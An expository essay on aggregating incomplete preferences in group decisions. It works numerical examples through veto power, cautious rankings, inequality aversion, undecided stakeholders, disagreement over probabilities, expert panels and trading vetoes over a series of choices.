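| Alice's weight | Weighted sum for X | Weighted sum for Y | Coherent ranking | Decisive ranking |
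|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 1.8 to 2.2 | 2.4 to 2.6 | Y above X | Y above X |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 1.4 to 2.6 | 2.2 to 2.8 | Unranked | Y above X |
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | 2 to 3 | Unranked | Y above X |

With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, Y scores higher than X under every admissible weighting, so Bob loses his veto over this change. He keeps it with weights from 0.2 to 0.8, because X then scores higher under some weightings. When Alice's weight is 0.2, for example, X gets 2.6 and Y gets 2.2.

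More generally, suppose a change makes Alice better off and Bob worse off, and Alice's lowest admissible weight is a. Bob can block the change unless her gain is at least (1 − a)/a times his loss, which is 1½ times if a is 0.4 and 4 times if a is 0.2. When we move from X to Y, Alice gains 2 and Bob loses 1. Her gain is twice his loss, which is enough if a is 0.4 but not if a is 0.2.

To block every change that costs him anything, however small the cost and however large other people's gains, Bob needs the weight set to include the weighting that gives him everything. Suppose the set leaves this weighting out. Danan's weight sets include their own limits, so there is a largest weight m that Bob can get, and m is less than 1. Now consider a change that costs Bob 1 and gives everyone else G. If his weight is b, the weighted sum changes by

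(1 − b)G − b.

This is smallest when b equals m. Once G reaches m/(1 − m), the weighted sum doesn't fall under any admissible weighting, so the group ranks the change at least as high as staying put, and Bob can't block it. But if the set includes the weighting that gives Bob all the weight, he can block any change that makes him worse off, because it lowers the weighted sum under that weighting.

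Danan's sets also contain every average of their members. Therefore, if every stakeholder has a full veto, the set contains all possible weightings, and the coherent ranking is the unanimity rule. With any weaker protection, some stakeholder has to accept a loss if others gain enough.

The group then has to say what counts as enough, which requires a common unit. If Bob triples his scores, Y beats X only when Alice's weight is more than 0.6. With weights from 0.4 to 0.6, the coherent ranking now puts X above Y, although nobody's preferences have changed. The coherent ranking depends only on gains and losses, so it doesn't matter where each person sets zero. The decisive ranking needs a common zero as well as a common unit, because adding 2 to all of Alice's scores raises a weighted sum by more when her weight is higher. A group that can compare people's gains but not their levels could therefore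 limit everyone's veto, but it couldn't use the lowest weighted sum to fill the remaining gaps in the ranking.

### How cautious does the group have to be?

Danan also replaces consistency and egalitarian default with a single weaker axiom. For each option, he looks at which equal-score options rank above and below it in the coherent ranking. If the group admits every weighting, X is at least as good as an option that gives everyone 1 or less, and no better than one that gives everyone 3 or more. Alice and Bob disagree about how X compares with equal-score options between 1 and 3, and about how Y compares with those between 2 and 3.

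The new axiom, *egalitarian dominance*, says that if both ends of this band are at least as high for one option as for another, the first option ranks at least as high in the decisive ranking. Here it favours Y, whose band starts higher and ends at the same point. With the other axioms, it implies that the group scores each option by

α × (lowest weighted sum) + (1 − α) × (highest weighted sum),

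where α is a number from 0 to 1 that is the same for every option. If α is 1, this is the cautious rule, but the axioms allow any other value as well.

The value of α matters when one band lies inside another. E has the same score for Alice and Bob, so its band is the single point 1½, which is inside X's band. X gets α + 3(1 − α) = 3 − 2α, so it ranks above E when α is less than ¾ and below E when α is more than ¾. Both rankings are compatible with everything Alice and Bob agree on.

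For two people who admit every weighting, setting α to ½ ranks options by their average score, or equivalently by the sum. So Harsanyi's sum with equal weights and Rawls's maximin are both completions of the same unanimity rule, and differ here only in α. When α is between ½ and 1, the formula is equivalent to Gajdos and Kandil's, with θ = 2α − 1. For larger groups, setting α to ½ gives the midpoint between the best-off and worst-off people's scores and ignores everyone else's, which is harder to defend than an average.

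Diamond's example gives some reason to choose a high α. The option that gives Alice 1 and Bob 0 scores 1 − α, and the coin flip scores ½, so the group prefers the flip only if α is above ½. But any α above ½ is enough, so a group that wants maximin (α = 1) has to accept complete caution as a separate premise.

### Comparing sure sums of money

When the outcomes are sums of money, the group can apply caution without choosing a scale for anyone's utility. Cerreia-Vioglio suggested ranking lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent among the group's members. A person's certainty equivalent for a lottery is the sure sum they consider exactly as good as the lottery.

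Suppose Alice and Bob manage a fund together. Alice's utility equals the amount of money in the fund, and Bob's is the square root of that amount. For Alice, an even chance of £0 or £100 is as good as a sure £50. For Bob, the same lottery is only as good as a sure £25, because his expected utility is half of √100, or 5, which equals √25.

If the alternative is a sure £30, Alice prefers the lottery and Bob prefers the £30, so the unanimity rule doesn't rank the two options. The lottery's lowest certainty equivalent is £25, so the cautious group takes the £30. If the alternative were a sure £20, both would prefer the lottery, and the group would choose it.

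Maximin on the 0–1 scale gives a different answer. The lottery scores 0.5 for both of them, while the sure £30 scores 0.3 for Alice and about 0.55 for Bob. The lowest score is 0.5 for the lottery and 0.3 for the sure £30, so the group takes the lottery. The answers differ because the sure £30 has two scores on the 0–1 scale, but its certainty equivalent is £30 for everyone. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues make the same point about Maccheroni's maximin rule, in which even a sure outcome has several evaluations. They say his rule therefore can't explain why people find certainty especially attractive.

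Their own theorem starts with an incomplete ranking that satisfies every expected-utility axiom except completeness and always ranks more money above less. They prove that it has exactly one cautious completion, meaning one that preserves its comparisons and ranks a sure sum strictly above a lottery unless the incomplete ranking puts the lottery at least as high. This completion ranks lotteries by their lowest certainty equivalent across the set of utilities that represents the incomplete ranking. The reasoning is the same as in the farmer's case, with sure sums of money in place of sure utilities.

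The completion satisfies part of the independence axiom. If a lottery ranks at least as high as a sure sum, it still does after the group mixes both with the same third lottery. But if the sure sum ranks higher, mixing may reverse the order, because the group is no longer certain to receive that sum.

This fits the pattern in Allais's example, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky found in an experiment. They asked 95 people to choose between 3,000 for certain and an 80% chance of 4,000, and then between a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000. The chances of winning in the second pair are a quarter of those in the first, so independence requires people to choose the same prize both times. In the first choice, 80% took the sure 3,000. More than half of all subjects took it and then chose the 20% chance of 4,000, which violates independence.

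Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues reproduce this pattern with only two utility functions, −e^(−0.0002x) and x^0.8. With the first function, the 80% chance of 4,000 is worth a sure 2,904, which is less than 3,000. With the second, the 20% chance of 4,000 is worth 535 and the 25% chance of 3,000 is worth 530. Each of these is the lower of the gamble's two values, so the rule chooses the sure 3,000 over the 80% chance of 4,000, and the 20% chance of 4,000 over the 25% chance of 3,000.

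*Caution and Reference Effects* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2022) uses a related model to explain loss aversion and the endowment effect, people's tendency to value something more once they own it. These results suggest that caution describes how many individuals choose, but they don't show that Alice should accept Bob's valuation of the fund's lotteries.

Alice has a particular reason to object. Bob's certainty equivalent is never higher than hers, so the group always makes the choices Bob would make by himself. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues note that the same thing happens whenever all the utility functions are powers of x with exponents between 0 and 1, because the most risk-averse function then always gives the lowest certainty equivalent. Their two-function example avoids this because neither function gives the lower value for every lottery. Adding members can only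 make the group more cautious, since a new function can lower the lowest certainty equivalent but can't raise it.

The method works for a shared fund because everyone ranks the sure outcomes in the same order. Alice and Bob can't use it for X and Y, which they rank differently. If the money went to them separately, they could compare their certainty equivalents, but the group would then treat £30 for Alice as equal to £30 for Bob even if one of them needed it far more.

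### Leaving open how much inequality matters

A group may agree to compare people's utilities and to treat everyone alike, but still disagree about how much total utility to sacrifice for equality. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, think this is common in global environmental policy and in responses to pandemics. They follow Amartya Sen's view that a partial ranking can lead to practical solutions even without complete agreement.

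Miyagishima and Yoshida assume continuity and the stronger Pareto principle, and add two conditions. Transferring utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one must not make things worse, as long as the two don't change places. People who have the same utility under both options must not affect the ranking. It follows that one option is at least as good as another exactly when every function in a certain set gives it at least as high a total. Each function transforms everyone's utility in the same way and adds up the results. The transformations are increasing and concave, so an extra unit of utility never counts for more when it goes to someone who is better off. Miyagishima and Yoshida interpret the set as the range of opinions in society about inequality.

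All of these functions treat Alice and Bob alike and satisfy the stronger Pareto principle, so they rank Y above X, as in the first section. Bob would be worse off with Y, but he has no veto.

Options S and T are harder to rank. S gives Alice 0.3 and Bob 1, while T gives Alice 0.5 and Bob 0.6. For each of four transformations, the table shows the score that, if both people had it, would be exactly as good as the option.

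| Transformation of utility u | S | T | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| u (the ordinary sum) | 0.65 | 0.55 | S |
| √u | 0.60 | 0.55 | S |
| log u | 0.55 | 0.55 | Tie |
| −1/u | 0.46 | 0.55 | T |

The transformations lower down the table reflect a stronger aversion to inequality. They reduce the value of S a good deal but hardly affect T, where the scores are already close. If the group's members hold all four views between them, S and T stay unranked. If each member holds one of the first two views, the group ranks S higher, even though they still disagree about how much inequality matters.

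For two people, one option ranks at least as high as another under all increasing concave transformations exactly when its lowest score and its sum are both at least as high. The group can therefore use every comparison on which maximin and the equal-weighted sum agree before it chooses between them.

Miyagishima and Yoshida leave the remaining pairs unranked. If the group used egalitarian default to fill these gaps, it would judge each option by the lowest number in its column, 0.46 for S and 0.55 for T, and choose T. If the set contained every concave transformation, the lowest value would approach the worst-off person's score, and the group would again be using maximin. With these four transformations, −1/u always gives the lowest value, so the member who is most averse to inequality decides every case, just as Bob decides for the fund.

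## What if stakeholders are undecided about their values or disagree about the facts?

So far, Alice and Bob have each had one utility function. But a stakeholder can be as undecided as Aumann's cocoa drinker, in which case she needs a utility set. The group may also need a utility set for someone who is not undecided, if it has only partial information about her preferences. In both cases, the group has to combine several sets instead of several functions.

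Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2015), in *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem with Incomplete Preferences*, extend Harsanyi's theorem to this case. They assume that the group and all its members satisfy every expected-utility axiom except completeness, and that the group follows the Pareto principle. Every utility function in the group's set then has the form

u₀ = θ₁u₁ + … + θₙuₙ + a constant,

where uᵢ is one of stakeholder i's functions and no weight θᵢ is negative. The group may have many such functions, each with its own weights and its own pick from the members' sets.

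The proof uses the cones of acceptable switches from the second section. By the Pareto principle, the group accepts every switch that all its members accept. If one of the group's functions were not a weighted sum of this kind, some of these switches would lower its value, and the group would have to reject them, contradicting the principle. When members have infinitely many functions, the group's function is sometimes only the limit of a sequence of such sums.

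For example, suppose Alice's gain from having x instead of y lies between −1 and 2, depending on which of her functions she uses, and Bob's gain is 1. The theorem allows the group to combine their values in very different ways:

| Functions used for Alice | Weight on Alice | Weighted gain from x | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | ½ | 0 to 1½ | x at least as high |
| All of them | 0 to 1 | −1 to 2 | Unranked |
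| The one most favourable to x | ½ | 1½ | x higher |
| The one least favourable to x | ⅔ | −⅓ | y higher |

With equal weights, Bob's gain is just enough to offset Alice's least favourable view of x. With the full weight set, Alice's doubts alone keep the pair unranked, because some of her functions rule out ranking x above y and others rule out ranking y above x. A stakeholder with a firm opinion can rule out only one of these rankings, so under the unanimity rule one undecided person can cause a deadlock that would otherwise take two people with opposite views.

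The group's weights can also depend on which of its members' functions it uses. In an example from Danan and colleagues, an undecided member gets a quarter of the weight under one of her functions and three quarters under another. Her weight then depends on what she turns out to want, which seems hard to justify to the other members.

### Can the group make up Alice's mind?

In the last two rows of the table, the group settles Alice's doubts by choosing a function for her. This is consistent with the theorem, which concerns a single set of members with fixed preferences. It is harder to find a rule for making this choice whatever the members prefer.

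Danan, Gajdos and Tallon (2012), in *Aggregating sets of von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities*, look for such a rule and add a version of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which the group's utilities for two options can depend only on its members' utilities for those two. The group must then apply each of its admissible weightings to every combination of its members' utility functions. The group can have a single utility function only if every member with any influence does, so it can't resolve anybody's indecision.

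If the group averages Alice's functions, her doubts about a third option can change its choice between x and y. Suppose she has two functions, which put her gain from having x instead of y at −1 and 2, for an average of ½. She then becomes unsure about a third option and splits the second function into two that differ only in how they value that option. Her gains are now −1, 2 and 2, which average 1. If Bob loses ¾ by having x instead of y, the equal-weighted sum switches from favoring y to favoring x, although nobody has changed their mind about either.

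The conflict between completeness and independence that Danan found, mentioned in the first section, shows that the problem is more general. No rule for combining utility sets meets all of these conditions:

- If every function of every member ties two options, so does the group. This is Pareto indifference.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on its members' utilities for those two.
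- The group's ranking is complete.
- The group's ranking satisfies independence.
- The group is not always indifferent between everything.

The first step of the proof is to establish what the ranking of x and y can depend on. By the first two conditions, it depends only on the utilities that the members' functions give to x and y. Independence then lets the group ignore whatever the two options have in common, which leaves only each member's range of possible gains. Independence also implies that if the group ranks x at least as high as y, it still does after these ranges are narrowed.

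| Step | Alice's gain from x | Bob's gain from x | Group's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | −1 to 2 | 1 | To be determined |
| Widen until symmetric | −2 to 2 | −1 to 1 | Tie |
| Narrow again | −1 to 2 | 1 | Tie |

Once the ranges are symmetric, swapping x and y makes no difference, because Alice's gain from y over x also runs from −2 to 2, and Bob's from −1 to 1. So if the group ranks one option at least as high as the other, it must also do the reverse. Completeness requires it to rank at least one of them at least as high as the other, so the two tie. Narrowing the ranges preserves the tie. But the same steps work for any ranges, even if everyone is certain to gain from x, so the group is indifferent between all options and breaks the last condition.

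Surprisingly, narrowing can't break a tie. Suppose there are four pairs of options, and Alice and Bob have the same four utility functions. Under each function, the gain from choosing the first option over the second is −2 for one pair and 2 for the other three, and the pair with the loss is different for each function. The gain for every pair therefore ranges from −2 to 2, so the group has to treat all four pairs as ties. By independence, an equal lottery over the four first options then ties with an equal lottery over the four second options. But under every function, the gain from choosing the first lottery is (−2 + 2 + 2 + 2)/4 = 1. Alice's and Bob's doubts about the individual pairs cancel out, so both are certain to gain from the first lottery, but the group is still indifferent.

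Using the midpoint of each person's range violates independence, because it ties the four pairs but still ranks the first lottery above the second. Averaging Alice's functions respects independence but makes the ranking depend on irrelevant options. Danan also considers a weaker condition on irrelevant options, which the sum of 0–1 normalised utilities satisfies. Even with this weaker condition, the impossibility remains under a somewhat stronger form of Pareto indifference.

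This may not matter to a group that decides only once. It can ask Alice to choose a function, or choose one for her, without having a policy for every other set of preferences she might have had. The theorem matters more for an institution that must apply the same rule to many undecided people.

### Who is worst off if Alice doesn't know how she feels?

Danan's response is to give up either completeness or independence, as in the two-stage theorem of the previous section. The coherent ranking now requires agreement across every combination of the members' functions as well as every admissible weighting. The decisive ranking uses each person's lowest utility for an option, so the score of x is

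min over θ in Θ of [θ₁ min u₁(x) + … + θₙ min uₙ(x)],

where each inner minimum runs over one person's utility set. With the full weight set, this is maximin over all the functions of all the members.

The gains from x in the earlier example could come from these scores:

| | x | y |
|---|---|---|
| Alice, first function | 2 | 3 |
| Alice, second function | 3 | 1 |
| Bob | 3 | 2 |

The lowest score is 2 for x and 1 for y, so maximin ranks x higher. This comparison uses Alice's first function for x and her second for y, regardless of which one she would endorse.

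Under y, Alice's score lies between 1 and 3 and Bob's is 2, so it isn't clear which of them is worse off. Burone and Decancq (2026), in *Incomplete Preferences, Well-Being Measurement, and the Identification of the Worst-Off*, argue that this makes a further value judgement unavoidable. Incomplete preferences give a range for a person's well-being instead of a number, and any method that ranks everybody has to decide how to rank people whose ranges overlap. Danan's formula treats Alice as though her score were 1, so an undecided person gets more protection than a decided one whose score is in the middle of the same range. Alice could exploit this by claiming to have an additional way of evaluating an option, under which it is terrible.

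### Counting silence

In the last row of the first table, the group ranks y above x, although Bob prefers x and Alice is undecided. Nobody ranks y at least as high as x, but the Pareto principle doesn't rule this out, because it applies only when every member has reached a verdict. Kurata and Nakamura propose a *dual Pareto principle* to cover such cases, under which the group doesn't rank one option at least as high as another if no member does.

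They prove that under this principle, if we take any one function from each member, the group's utility set must contain some weighted sum of those functions, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The theorem assumes there are two outcomes that every function of every member ranks in the same strict order.

To prove one direction, suppose nobody ranks y at least as high as x. Then every member has at least one function that gives x a strictly higher value. The group keeps some weighted sum of these functions, which also gives x a strictly higher value, so the group can't rank y at least as high as x. For the other direction, Kurata and Nakamura suppose that the group has dropped some combination. They then use a separating hyperplane to construct two lotteries such that every function in that combination gives the first a higher value and every function of the group gives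 the second at least as high a value as the first.

The dual principle therefore mirrors the ordinary one. Kurata and Nakamura also consider a weaker condition, *non-reversal*, which only forbids the group from ranking y at least as high as x when everyone strictly prefers x to y.

| Principle | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Pareto | Every group function is a weighted sum of some combination of members' functions |
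| Dual Pareto | Every combination of members' functions has a weighted sum among the group's functions |
| Non-reversal | At least one combination has a weighted sum among the group's functions |

For example, suppose Alice and Bob each have the cocoa drinker's utility functions, which value coffee at 0, tea at 100 and cocoa at anything from 40 to 60. Under the Pareto principle alone, the group could settle on 50 for cocoa and rank a 55% chance of tea above it, although neither Alice nor Bob would make that comparison. Under the dual principle, the group must keep the functions that value cocoa at 40 and at 60, because both members have them. If it follows both principles, its utility set must match theirs, up to the choice of scale.

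The dual principle restricts which functions the group may drop but hardly restricts the weights. The unanimity rule satisfies the principle, and so does the equal-weighted sum if the group includes all of Alice's functions in it. The principle is therefore a reasonable answer to the worry that a planner will pick whichever of Alice's functions suits him.

Whether a stakeholder's lack of a ranking should count for this much depends on the reason for it. Alice may have weighed x and y and found good reasons on both sides, or she may not have had time to read the proposal. In the second case, her lack of a ranking is poor evidence about what the group should do. But the principle applies only when no stakeholder is prepared to rank one option at least as high as the other, and it is hard to see what would entitle the group to make that judgement on its own.

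### Which probabilities can the group use?

Stakeholders who know what they want may still disagree about what will happen. *Robust Social Decisions* (Danan, Gajdos and colleagues, 2016) uses climate policy as an example. Suppose the French government thinks the chance of global warming reaching 4°C under some policy is between 10% and 50%, while the British government thinks it is between 40% and 60%. The European Commission has to evaluate the policy on behalf of both.

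In their model, each member has one utility function and a set of plausible probabilities, and compares policies by unanimity over that set, as Bewley's decision makers do. The model also assumes that for each member, there are two outcomes that matter only to her. The group then satisfies the Pareto principle exactly when two things hold:

- Its utility function is a weighted sum of its members' functions, with no negative weights.
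- It uses only probabilities that every member with a positive weight considers plausible.

If both governments count, the Commission must therefore use probabilities between 40% and 50%.

Suppose the Commission used 30% instead. Consider a policy that affects only Britain, giving it 6 units of utility if warming reaches 4°C and −4 if not. Britain breaks even if the chance of 4°C is 40% and gains if it is higher, so it accepts the policy. At 30%, the expected value is −1, so the Commission would reject a policy that Britain wants and France doesn't mind.

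Shared probabilities avoid this problem. If both governments rank one policy at least as high as another under all their probabilities, including 45%, then neither expects to lose at 45% by switching to the first, so the weighted sum can't fall.

Each member can therefore veto a probability by ruling it out, which gives confident members an advantage. If Britain were certain that the chance is exactly 45%, the Commission would have to use 45%, however unsure France was. And if France's range were 10% to 30%, no probability would be acceptable to both. The Commission could then satisfy the Pareto principle only by giving one of the governments no weight.

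### Agreement for opposite reasons

It seems odd that a disagreement about facts can remove all of somebody's influence over values. This happens because people's disagreements about everything else can lead them to agree on a decision. Kurata and Nakamura (2025) illustrate this in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* with two politicians, called Alice and Bob here. The status quo gives each of them 0. A reform gives one 30 and the other −70, and who gains depends on which of two states of the world occurs.

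| | State A | State B | Expected, if A has probability 0.8 | Expected, if A has probability 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 30 | −70 | 10 | −50 |
| Bob | −70 | 30 | −50 | 10 |
| Sum | −40 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

Suppose first that Alice is sure the probability of state A is 0.8 and Bob is sure it is 0.2. Each expects to gain 10 from the reform, so by the Pareto principle the group should adopt it. But the sum of their utilities falls by 40 whatever happens. Economists call this *spurious unanimity*, because Alice and Bob agree only when their opposite beliefs offset their opposite interests. They may be free to make such a bet between themselves, but their agreement is no reason for a group that cares about them both to think the reform is good for them.

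In Kurata and Nakamura's own version, both politicians consider every probability from 0.2 to 0.8 plausible, so each one's expected utility from the reform ranges from −50 to 10. Neither can rank the reform against the status quo, so the ordinary Pareto principle doesn't apply. Because both politicians have the same set of probabilities, the theorem of Danan and colleagues allows the group to give weight to both.

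The dual principle does apply. Neither Alice nor Bob ranks the status quo at least as high as the reform, because Alice would gain from the reform if the probability of state A were 0.8, and Bob would gain if it were 0.2. So the group must not rank the status quo at least as high as the reform either. But with equal weights, the reform is worse than the status quo in both states, so it is worse whatever the probabilities are.

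Unequal weights don't prevent this conflict, because a reform with different stakes can reproduce it. If Alice has three quarters of the weight, the conflict arises when Bob's stakes are three times as large, so that he gets −210 in state A and 90 in state B. Bob gives state A a probability of 0.2, so he still expects to gain 30. The weighted sum is ¾ × 30 − ¼ × 210 = −30 in state A, and also −30 in state B. Whenever both have positive weight, some reform produces this conflict.

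Kurata and Nakamura conclude that the dual principle almost always makes one member a dictator over values. The group has to adopt that member's utility function and include all of her probabilities in its own set. Several members can have positive weights only if they all hold the same single probability. If the group also follows the ordinary Pareto principle, its probabilities must be exactly the dictator's.

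The dual principle does much worse here than it did for undecided values because a judgement is so easy to withhold. Alice and Bob each rank one option at least as high as another only if they do so at every probability in their shared set, so their agreement can't depend on using different probabilities. But each withholds that judgement if the ranking fails at even one probability, and it can fail for Alice at one end of the range and for Bob at the other.

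### Restricting the principle

Danan and colleagues suggest applying the Pareto principle only to policies whose possible outcomes all members value in the same way, up to the choice of scale. For example, a policy might lead either to prosperity, which everybody wants, or to a flood, which everybody fears. The reform is excluded because Alice and Bob want opposite outcomes from it.

Under this restricted principle, the group can use any weighted average of probabilities that its members consider plausible. The Commission could use any probability from 10% to 60%, even if France's range shrank to between 10% and 30%. Both governments keep their weight, but the Commission has much less guidance about what to believe.

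The economists Brunnermeier, Simsek and Xiong earlier proposed a "belief-neutral" criterion, which ranks one policy above another only if it is better under every average of people's beliefs. *Robust Social Planning* (2025) describes this criterion as a special case of the same framework and notes that it leaves some policies unranked.

Kurata and Nakamura restrict their dual principle in the same way, and it no longer produces a dictator. Suppose Alice and Bob both get 30 from the reform in state A and −70 in state B, so it is worth adopting only if the probability of A is at least 0.7. Alice thinks the probability is between 0.6 and 0.8, and Bob thinks it is between 0.2 and 0.3, so neither ranks the reform at least as high as the status quo. Under the restricted Pareto principle, the group could still do so by adopting only Alice's highest probability, 0.8. The restricted dual principle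 prevents this because it requires the group to keep some weighted average of any probability of Alice's and any probability of Bob's. For Alice's 0.6 and Bob's 0.3, the group must keep a probability from 0.3 to 0.6, and the reform is a loss at every probability in that range.

A single probability such as 0.5 would satisfy the principle in this example, so the group could still have a complete ranking. If Alice's and Bob's ranges shared more than one probability, the group would have to keep all the shared ones and couldn't have a complete ranking. For France and Britain, the restricted dual principle would require the Commission to keep every probability from 40% to 50%, though it could add others. The unrestricted Pareto principle would prevent it from using any probability outside that range.

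Kurata and Nakamura address the worry that these restrictions ignore sound agreements between people whose values differ only slightly. They propose a test in which each person evaluates the options using everyone's probabilities, including their own. If they all still agree, the group must follow their agreement. This test covers many more policies, but Kurata and Nakamura prove that it places exactly the same limits on what the group may believe. The reform with opposite stakes fails the test because Alice would expect to lose 50 if she used Bob's probability of 0.2.

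### What does maximin do with the reform?

Maximin's answer depends on whose probabilities the group uses for each person.

| Probabilities of state A | Alice's expected utility | Bob's expected utility | Lowest | Maximin choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's own 0.8, Bob's own 0.2 | 10 | 10 | 10 | Reform |
| 0.5 for both | −20 | −20 | −20 | Status quo |
| 0.2 to 0.8 for both | −50 to 10 | −50 to 10 | −50 | Status quo |

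In the first row, maximin adopts a reform that is certain to leave one of them 70 worse off. Maximin satisfies the Pareto principle, so it must follow any unanimous agreement, even a spurious one. Its focus on the worst-off person doesn't help here, because each person's score already includes their own optimism. If the group instead uses the same probability for both, their expected utilities add up to −40, so at least one of them expects to lose 20 or more and maximin keeps the status quo. A group that disagrees about the facts should therefore agree on probabilities before it uses maximin to compare people.

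The group doesn't have to agree on a single probability. Danan and colleagues show that if it completes its ranking in a transitive way that meets a mild continuity condition, it always scores a policy between the policy's lowest and highest expected utility. A more cautious group scores it closer to the lowest, and the degree of caution may differ from policy to policy. Suppose a policy is worth 100 to the group if warming stays below 4°C and nothing otherwise. If the probability of reaching 4°C is between 40% and 50%, the policy's expected utility is between 50 and 60, so caution matters little. If the range is 10% to 60%, expected utility is between 40 and 90, and the group's evaluation depends mostly on how cautious it chooses to be.

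### Experts who disagree

Disagreement about facts is easier to handle when everyone has the same values. Crès, Gilboa and Vieille (2010), in *Aggregation of Multiple Prior Opinions*, imagine someone considering a business venture that will fail if the globe warms by 3 or 4°C. She consults several experts, who adopt her utility function but give different probabilities. Each expert may give a range of probabilities, and judges an option by its lowest expected utility over that range.

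The most cautious method allows every probability that any expert considers possible. If nine experts put the chance of warming at 40% and one puts it at 10%, the range is 10% to 40%. The range would be the same if nine said 10% and one said 40%, so this method ignores how many experts hold each view. Crès and colleagues therefore use a set of weightings over the experts, much like the weight sets for stakeholders. If each expert's weight must lie between 0.05 and 0.2, the range is 34% to 38.5% in the first case and 11.5% to 16% in the second.

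The decision maker can apply the weights in two ways. She can average the experts' probabilities and find the lowest expected utility herself, or she can ask each expert for a single worst-case value and take the lowest weighted average of those. Crès and colleagues prove that both methods always give the same result. Suppose the venture is worth 100 without warming and nothing with it. One expert puts the chance of warming at 10% to 20% and another at 30% to 50%, so their worst-case values are 80 and 50. If the first expert's weight can be anything from ¼ to ¾, the lowest weighted average is ¼ × 80 + ¾ × 50 = 57.5. If she averages the probabilities instead, the highest chance of warming is ¼ × 20% + ¾ × 50% = 42.5%, so the lowest expected utility is also 57.5.

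The Pareto principle is not enough to derive this rule from a single panel of experts. Suppose one expert thinks state 1 is at least as likely as state 2, and another thinks the reverse. The only probability of state 1 that both accept is one half. A decision maker who adopts it never goes against a unanimous opinion, but she has no doubt about the probability, even though both experts are very unsure of it. Crès and colleagues object that the experts' pessimism should not cancel out.

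They exclude such cases with a stronger axiom. If every expert values an option at least as highly as the average of their own values for two others, the decision maker must do so too, using the decision maker's own values. Take one bet that pays 1 in state 1 and another that pays 1 in state 2. Each expert values one of the bets at ½ and the other at 0, for an average of ¼, so both value a sure 0.3 above the average. The decision maker who has settled on one half values both bets at ½, so a sure 0.3 falls below the average, which violates the axiom.

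Hill (2018), in *Unanimity and the aggregation of multiple prior opinions*, shows that the ordinary Pareto condition is enough if the rule must work for every possible panel of experts and the value of an option depends only on the experts' values for it. In the example, the decision maker's value is always the higher of the two experts' values. If she applied that formula to experts who gave exact probabilities of 20% and 80%, she would side with the more optimistic expert on each option, so she would no longer be using a worst-case rule.

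Danan and colleagues' theorem would also require a probability of one half if the two experts were stakeholders with different interests. Whether it makes sense to use only shared probabilities depends on where the ranges come from. If each expert has ruled out some probabilities using evidence that the other lacks, the decision maker should rule out both sets, and the remaining probabilities are well supported. If the experts just trust different models, the overlap may be a coincidence, and averaging with some doubt about the weights is safer.

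The weights also mean different things for experts and stakeholders. Crès and colleagues interpret an expert's weight as the probability that she is the one who is right, so considering the worst case over weightings protects the decision maker against trusting the wrong person. Alice and Bob's weights can't have this meaning when they disagree about values, because neither of them is mistaken about what they want.

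## What happens over a series of decisions?

So far, Alice and Bob have made one decision at a time. Most groups make many decisions, and a rule that looks sensible for each one can do badly over the whole series.

A group that makes a series of decisions by majority vote can pay to end up where it started. If the voters in the majority cycle described earlier hold A, a majority of them will pay a small fee to swap it for C. Another majority will then pay to swap C for B, and a third will pay to swap B for A, leaving the group with A again and three fees poorer. In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth argued that this can't happen to a committee in which every member has a veto. Such a committee makes a change only if no member loses by it, so nobody's score ever falls. Returning to A with less money would lower the members' scores, so at least one of them would have blocked a step along the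 way.

But where the committee ends up depends on where it starts and which offers come first. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, use themselves as an example. David and John are sharing a pizza, and they score the toppings as follows:

| Topping | David | John | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sausage | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pepperoni | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Mushroom | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 3 | 1 | 1 |
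| Cheese | 0 | 0 | 0 |

David and John both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but David likes anchovy better than either and John likes it less. Suppose they hold cheese and can swap it. If the first offer is anchovy, they accept, and David then blocks a swap to pepperoni, so David ends up with 3 and John with 1. If the first offer is pepperoni, they accept, and John then blocks a swap to anchovy, so David ends up with 2 and John with 3.

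Wentworth originally saw nothing wrong with this, since the committee never takes a loss. He later accepted that it can still miss gains.

### Trading vetoes

The argument that changed his mind came from Nate Soares, another AI researcher, who retells their conversation in *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*. Suppose Alice and Bob will receive one of two offers, with equal chances. One gives Alice $1,000,000 and costs Bob $1, and the other does the reverse. If both keep their vetoes, one of them will veto whichever offer comes. If they agree beforehand to accept either one, each has an even chance of winning $1,000,000 and an even chance of losing $1.

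Wentworth and Lorell apply the same idea to the pizzas. John agrees not to block swaps from mushroom to anchovy, and in return David agrees not to block swaps from anchovy to pepperoni. For example, suppose they get only one offer. There is a 50% chance that they hold mushroom and can swap it for anchovy, and a 50% chance that they hold anchovy and can swap it for pepperoni.

| Who waives the veto | If they start with mushroom | If they start with anchovy | David expects | John expects |
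|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Mushroom | Anchovy | 2 | 1½ |
| John only | Anchovy | Anchovy | 3 | 1 |
| David only | Mushroom | Pepperoni | 1½ | 2½ |
| Both | Anchovy | Pepperoni | 2½ | 2 |

Both gain if both waive. They still eat anchovy half the time, but pepperoni has replaced mushroom in the other half.

The exchange is less balanced when one kind of offer is more common. Suppose they start with mushroom only 10% of the time and with anchovy 90% of the time. If both keep their vetoes, David's expected score is 2.8 and John's is 1.1. If both waive them, David's falls to 2.1, because he gives up anchovy far more often than he gains it. Wentworth and Lorell solve this by randomising the contract. John always waives his veto, and a random draw when they sign decides whether David waives his.

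| Chance that David waives | David expects | John expects |
|---|---|---|
| 1/18 | 2.95 | 1.1 |
| 1/9 | 2.9 | 1.2 |
| 2/9 | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 1 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

Any chance between 1/18 and 2/9 makes both better off than they were with vetoes. If the chance is 1/9, they eat anchovy exactly as often as before, and pepperoni replaces mushroom in the remaining 10% of cases.

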